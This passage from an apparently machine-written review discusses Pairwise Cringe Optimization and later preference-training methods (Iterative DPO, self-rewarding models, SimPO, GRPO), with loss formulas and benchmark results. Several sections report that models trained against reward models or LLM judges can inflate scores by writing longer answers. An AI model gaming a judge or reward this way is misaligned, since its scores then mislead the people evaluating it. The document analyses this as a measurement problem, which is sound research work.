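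*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proves that DPO's training is sensitive to response length and introduces a modified loss that made responses 10–40% shorter while improving performance. Length could therefore have helped either method in Xu and colleagues' comparison.

Length can change win rates by much more than the gaps between these methods. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, studied AlpacaFarm's successor, which also has 805 instructions but uses GPT-4 Turbo as both the judge and the comparison model. When they asked GPT-4 Turbo for as much detail as possible, its answers won 64.3% of comparisons with its ordinary ones. When they asked it to be concise, its answers won 22.9%.

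Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero gives an estimate of the win rate if both responses were equally long. This narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. It also raised the benchmark's correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. Open models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback lost the most places.

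AlpacaEval's designers originally did not control for length because a judge should arguably prefer longer answers if people do. They later found that developers could exploit this bias in ways that would probably not work on people. Language-model judges may also favor longer answers more than people do. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, the measured bias towards longer responses was 17.3% for model judges and 12.9% for human ones.

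Papers on preference training now often report a length-controlled win rate and an average length alongside the raw win rate, as *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) does. But the length correction needs both long and short responses from each model, as *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out. If nearly all of a model's answers are long, the regression has little data for estimating how the model would do with short ones.

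### Independent tests

Nobody outside the original team appears to have published a replication of the AlpacaFarm results, with or without length control. The closest evidence comes from *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025), which compared eight losses, including DPO and Meng and colleagues' SimPO. It tried at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates in each main setting. After tuning, many previously reported advantages over DPO disappeared. Pairwise Cringe was not among the eight losses. It could be an exception, but a lead of one or two points over a DPO model whose settings are not listed is not strong evidence for that.

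The same study gives some indirect support to the larger gain over binary Cringe. Gorbatovski and colleagues distinguished pairwise losses, which depend on the difference between winner and loser, from pointwise losses, which raise the winner and lower the loser separately. Llama 3.1 8B models trained with the four pairwise losses had win rates of 19.0% to 21.5% on the ArenaHard benchmark, compared with 13.5% to 17.3% for the four pointwise losses. Mistral 7B showed the same split, but the smaller Llama 3.2 3B showed no clear one.

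Their proposed explanation is that pointwise losses keep using the model's capacity on pairs it already ranks correctly, which resembles Xu and colleagues' reason for adding the gate. The parallel is imperfect because Pairwise Cringe puts a pairwise gate on a pointwise loss. The study also covered only one round of training on fixed pairs, so its results don't directly apply to PCO's second round.

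## What did later work keep?

Pairwise Cringe Optimization combines the Pairwise Cringe loss with a procedure that trains a model in rounds on its own responses. The procedure became common in later work, but usually with DPO as the loss, and the Pairwise Cringe loss hardly appears in later experiments.

### The origins of Iterative DPO

Xu and colleagues themselves applied their two rounds of training to DPO, called the result Iterative DPO, and found that it scored only about a point below PCO. Their paper's first title, in December 2023, included the phrase "preference optimization", which the April 2024 revision changed to "iterative preference optimization".

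Training in rounds had more than one source. Adolphs and colleagues had done it in 2022, and Xiong, Dong and colleagues developed an iterative form of DPO in a theoretical paper published the same month as PCO, *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). They studied the usual goal of raising reward while penalizing drift from the starting model. They argued that training on a fixed set of pairs reaches the best model only if the pairs cover the whole space of prompts and responses, which is far too large for any dataset. Collecting new comparisons on the current model's responses helps fill the gaps. With this approach, a 7-billion-parameter model won 34.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.

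Versions of Iterative DPO differ in what they carry from one round to the next. Xiong and colleagues kept the original model as DPO's reference throughout, so the penalty limited total drift from that model. Other groups replaced the reference with the latest model after each round, which limits only the drift within a round. The model from which each round starts training can also matter. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) uses Iterative DPO to test whether repeated training strengthens a persona's traits. A misanthropic persona did not become more pronounced when each round restarted from the initial model, as in PCO.

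### Letting the model score itself

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), the next step, shares three of PCO's four authors. It notes that its training resembles PCO and calls it Iterative DPO. The method samples four responses per prompt and pairs the best with the worst, as before, but drops the separate reward model. Instead, the language model grades its own responses out of five against a written list of criteria.

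"Self-Rewarding Language Models" started from Llama 2 70B and measured win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2. The model scored 9.94% after a first round of ordinary SFT, then 15.38% and 20.44% after two successive rounds of DPO. Later in 2024, a 9-billion-parameter model trained by Meng and colleagues had a much higher win rate of 65.9% on the same benchmark.

The experiment shows that the whole process worked, but it does not isolate the effect of the rounds. Each DPO round also used new prompts and a different judge, because the model being trained was itself the judge. The win rates were not corrected for length, and performance on mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve.

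Having a model score its own responses was not clearly better than using a fixed reward model, as PCO does. *AIPO* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches on Mistral 7B. DPO reached 18.8% on ArenaHard when a separate reward model ranked the responses and 14.5% when Mistral ranked its own. However, Yuan and colleagues had used a much larger model and trained it on examples of grading, so self-scoring may have done worse in *AIPO* because Mistral ranked responses poorly.

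Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) later proved, in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, that one round of self-rewarding training can fail when the starting model spreads its probability thinly over many responses, and that the influence of a poor start shrinks exponentially with further rounds. The reward in their proof is the model's own log-probability for a response, not a grade. The result therefore explains how a model can become more consistent with itself, but does not show that its answers improve.

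### A likelihood term on the winner

In April 2024, the same group turned to reasoning, where Iterative DPO had brought little improvement. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 70B Chat on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The model generated 30 solutions to each problem, and the researchers paired solutions that reached the correct answer with ones that did not. They didn't need a reward model because the dataset includes the answers.

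They also changed the loss by adding a likelihood term on the winner:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|},$$

where $|y_w|$ is the winner's length in tokens. After one round, this loss gave 73.1% accuracy, compared with 61.8% for plain DPO on the same pairs. Without the extra term, the winners' log-probability fell during training. With it, the winners' log-probability rose.

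SFT on the winners could not replace the combined loss. On its own, it reached 65.2% and made both right and wrong solutions more likely. SFT followed by plain DPO reached 60.3%.

This result supports the use of a likelihood term on the winner, which the Pairwise Cringe loss already contained. It is not evidence for the gate or the token-by-token contrast, since Pang and colleagues used neither. Their likelihood term also keeps a constant weight, whereas the gate in PCO weakens the term as the margin grows. PCO was not the first method to include such a term. SLiC-HF, published earlier in 2023, had combined a margin on the model's own log-probabilities with an SFT term.

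Later results suggest that the term helps mainly when the winner's probability would otherwise fall. In a toy example in *Rethinking DPO* (2025), DPO drove the probabilities of both responses towards zero, and adding the term prevented this. But in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) found no benefit on mathematics problems when they regenerated the pairs often, which they attribute to the winners' log-probabilities not having fallen much without the term. Shen and colleagues found that the term had only a marginal effect on DPO run in rounds, although it helped their own modified loss.

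*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) helps to explain why preferred responses can become less likely during training. It describes a "squeezing effect" in DPO, in which lowering the probability of rejected responses that are already unlikely also lowers the probability of most other responses.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed DPO over whole training runs in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*. They separated the gradient that raises winners from the gradient that lowers losers, and estimated whether each moved the model towards the responses it gave at the end of training. On prompts like those in the training data, most of this movement came from raising the winners, and lowering the losers had no clear effect on it. On related but different prompts, lowering the losers did move the model towards its final responses, but only late in training.

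The Cringe term promotes a sampled alternative to each losing token, which is meant to control where the probability goes. Neither study tested the term, so it is unclear whether this control would improve on DPO's default behavior.

### How often should the pairs be regenerated?

A second training round usually adds data as well as newer responses, and either could explain a gain. To separate the two, Pang and colleagues trained for one round on twice as many pairs, which raised GSM8K accuracy from 73.1% to 74.8%. A second round on newly generated pairs instead raised it from 73.1% to 78.0%. The third and fourth rounds reached 81.1% and 81.6%, so the gains shrank quickly on a fixed set of problems.

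Shen and colleagues held the total number of pairs constant and varied how many rounds they divided it into. More rounds with fewer pairs in each gave better peak performance and more stable training, though going below 20,000 pairs per round added little. One drawback of training on the model's own responses was longer output. Even in a single round, replacing other models' responses with the model's own increased the average output from 1,623 to 2,198 characters, and further rounds increased it more.

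Lanchantin and colleagues, again including three of PCO's authors, tested the timing most directly. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT. A copy of the model generated responses, a reward model scored them, and the best and worst formed a pair for DPO. The DPO runs used the same main settings but differed in how often the researchers updated the copy to match the model being trained. In offline DPO, they never updated the copy.

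They also tested Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method based on PPO. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of $N$ responses and compares each reward with the group's average:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_j .$$

Training makes the tokens of a response more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. PPO usually needs a separate network to estimate how good a response is expected to be, and the group's average replaces that network.

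| Training | Copy updated | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | ArenaHard, GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 27.3% | 27.8% |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.2% | 38.2% |
| DPO | Every 10 steps | 81.6% | 43.0% |
| DPO | Every 5 steps | 78.7% | 49.8% |
| DPO | Every step | 83.1% | 50.4% |
| GRPO | Every step | 75.2% | 54.3% |

On AlpacaEval 2, updating the copy every 10 steps raised the win rate 28 points above that of offline DPO. Updating it at every step added another 1.5 points, which is within the noise because each win rate has a standard error of about one point. On ArenaHard, updating every 10 steps achieved less than half of the gain from updating at every step. GRPO scored highest on ArenaHard, but on AlpacaEval 2 it scored below all the frequently updated DPO runs. Offline DPO was the weakest trained model on both benchmarks.

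The best interval also depends on the task. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, offline DPO reached 53.7% accuracy. Updating every 100 steps gave 58.9%, as good as updating at every step (58.7%) or GRPO (58.1%). On the conversational prompts, however, updating every 100 steps made training too unstable to use.

Some of the gain on conversational prompts may come from exploiting the reward model, which favored long answers. Responses grew longer during the online runs. The researchers used a length-adjusted reward to choose among saved versions of each model, and the AlpacaEval figures correct for length, but neither step removes every way to inflate a model judge's score. When GPT-4o judged AlpacaEval instead of GPT-4 Turbo, online DPO's win rate was only about 60%, compared with just under 40% for offline DPO.

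PCO refreshed its responses far less often than these runs did. With a batch of 32 prompts, a model that refreshes its responses every 10 steps trains on about 320 pairs between refreshes. PCO's second round used about 30,000 fixed pairs. By the standards of 2025, that round is offline training on better-chosen data. The gain of about three points that Xu and colleagues measured therefore probably underestimates what fresh responses can add. It is hard to judge by how much, because the later study also had a stronger starting model and a different reward model.

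The choice of loss also mattered less in these results than whether the responses were fresh. On AlpacaEval 2, DPO and GRPO differ by 8 points when both use fresh responses, while DPO gains 30 points by moving from stale responses to fresh ones.

### Where the loss stands now

Lanchantin and colleagues cite PCO as evidence that training in rounds improves DPO, but they did not test its loss. The loss is also absent from the eight baselines that Meng and colleagues tuned for comparison with SimPO, and from the eight losses that Gorbatovski and colleagues compared in 2025. Shen and colleagues list it with other losses that need no reference model but do not test it.

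These are only a few papers, and other work may have used the loss. But a loss reported to outperform DPO would be a natural candidate for comparisons like these. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) still cites the original paper.

Surveys tend to group PCO with DPO. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) lists it as a DPO variant whose soft margin balances exploration and exploitation. That description is misleading because the gate only changes how much each pair counts, not which responses the model tries. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) give correct formulas for both Cringe losses in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey since updated with work from 2025. They place the losses under Iterative DPO, among methods that learn from the current model's responses. This fits PCO's second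 round, but the loss itself is not a form of DPO and works on any fixed set of pairs.

The closest well-known relative of the Pairwise Cringe loss is SimPO. Let $\bar{M}$ be the margin computed from average log-probabilities per token, as in PCO's printed code. The SimPO loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta \bar{M} - \gamma).$$

Like PCO's gate, SimPO compares the model's own margin with a fixed threshold, set by $\gamma$. But it trains on the margin directly, whereas PCO uses the margin to scale a token-level loss.

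Meng and colleagues argue for using the model's own probabilities, without a reference model. DPO rewards improvement over the reference model, so its loss can be low even when the winner is still less likely than the loser. After DPO training, the winner had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. Their method, SimPO, beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. The threshold $\gamma$ contributed to this gain, though by different amounts. Setting it to 0 lowered one Mistral model's win rate from 21.5% to 16.8%, but another's only from 32.1% to 30.9%.

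This is evidence for a margin without a reference model, but not for using that margin as a gate. There is also little reason to trace SimPO's design to PCO, because averaged log-probabilities were already a common way to rank candidates in beam search, and RRHF, another 2023 method, had used them in a preference loss. Averaging also did not solve the length problem once training moved to rounds. When Shen and colleagues trained with SimPO on self-generated pairs, scores rose quickly, but responses became much longer than with the other losses they tested.
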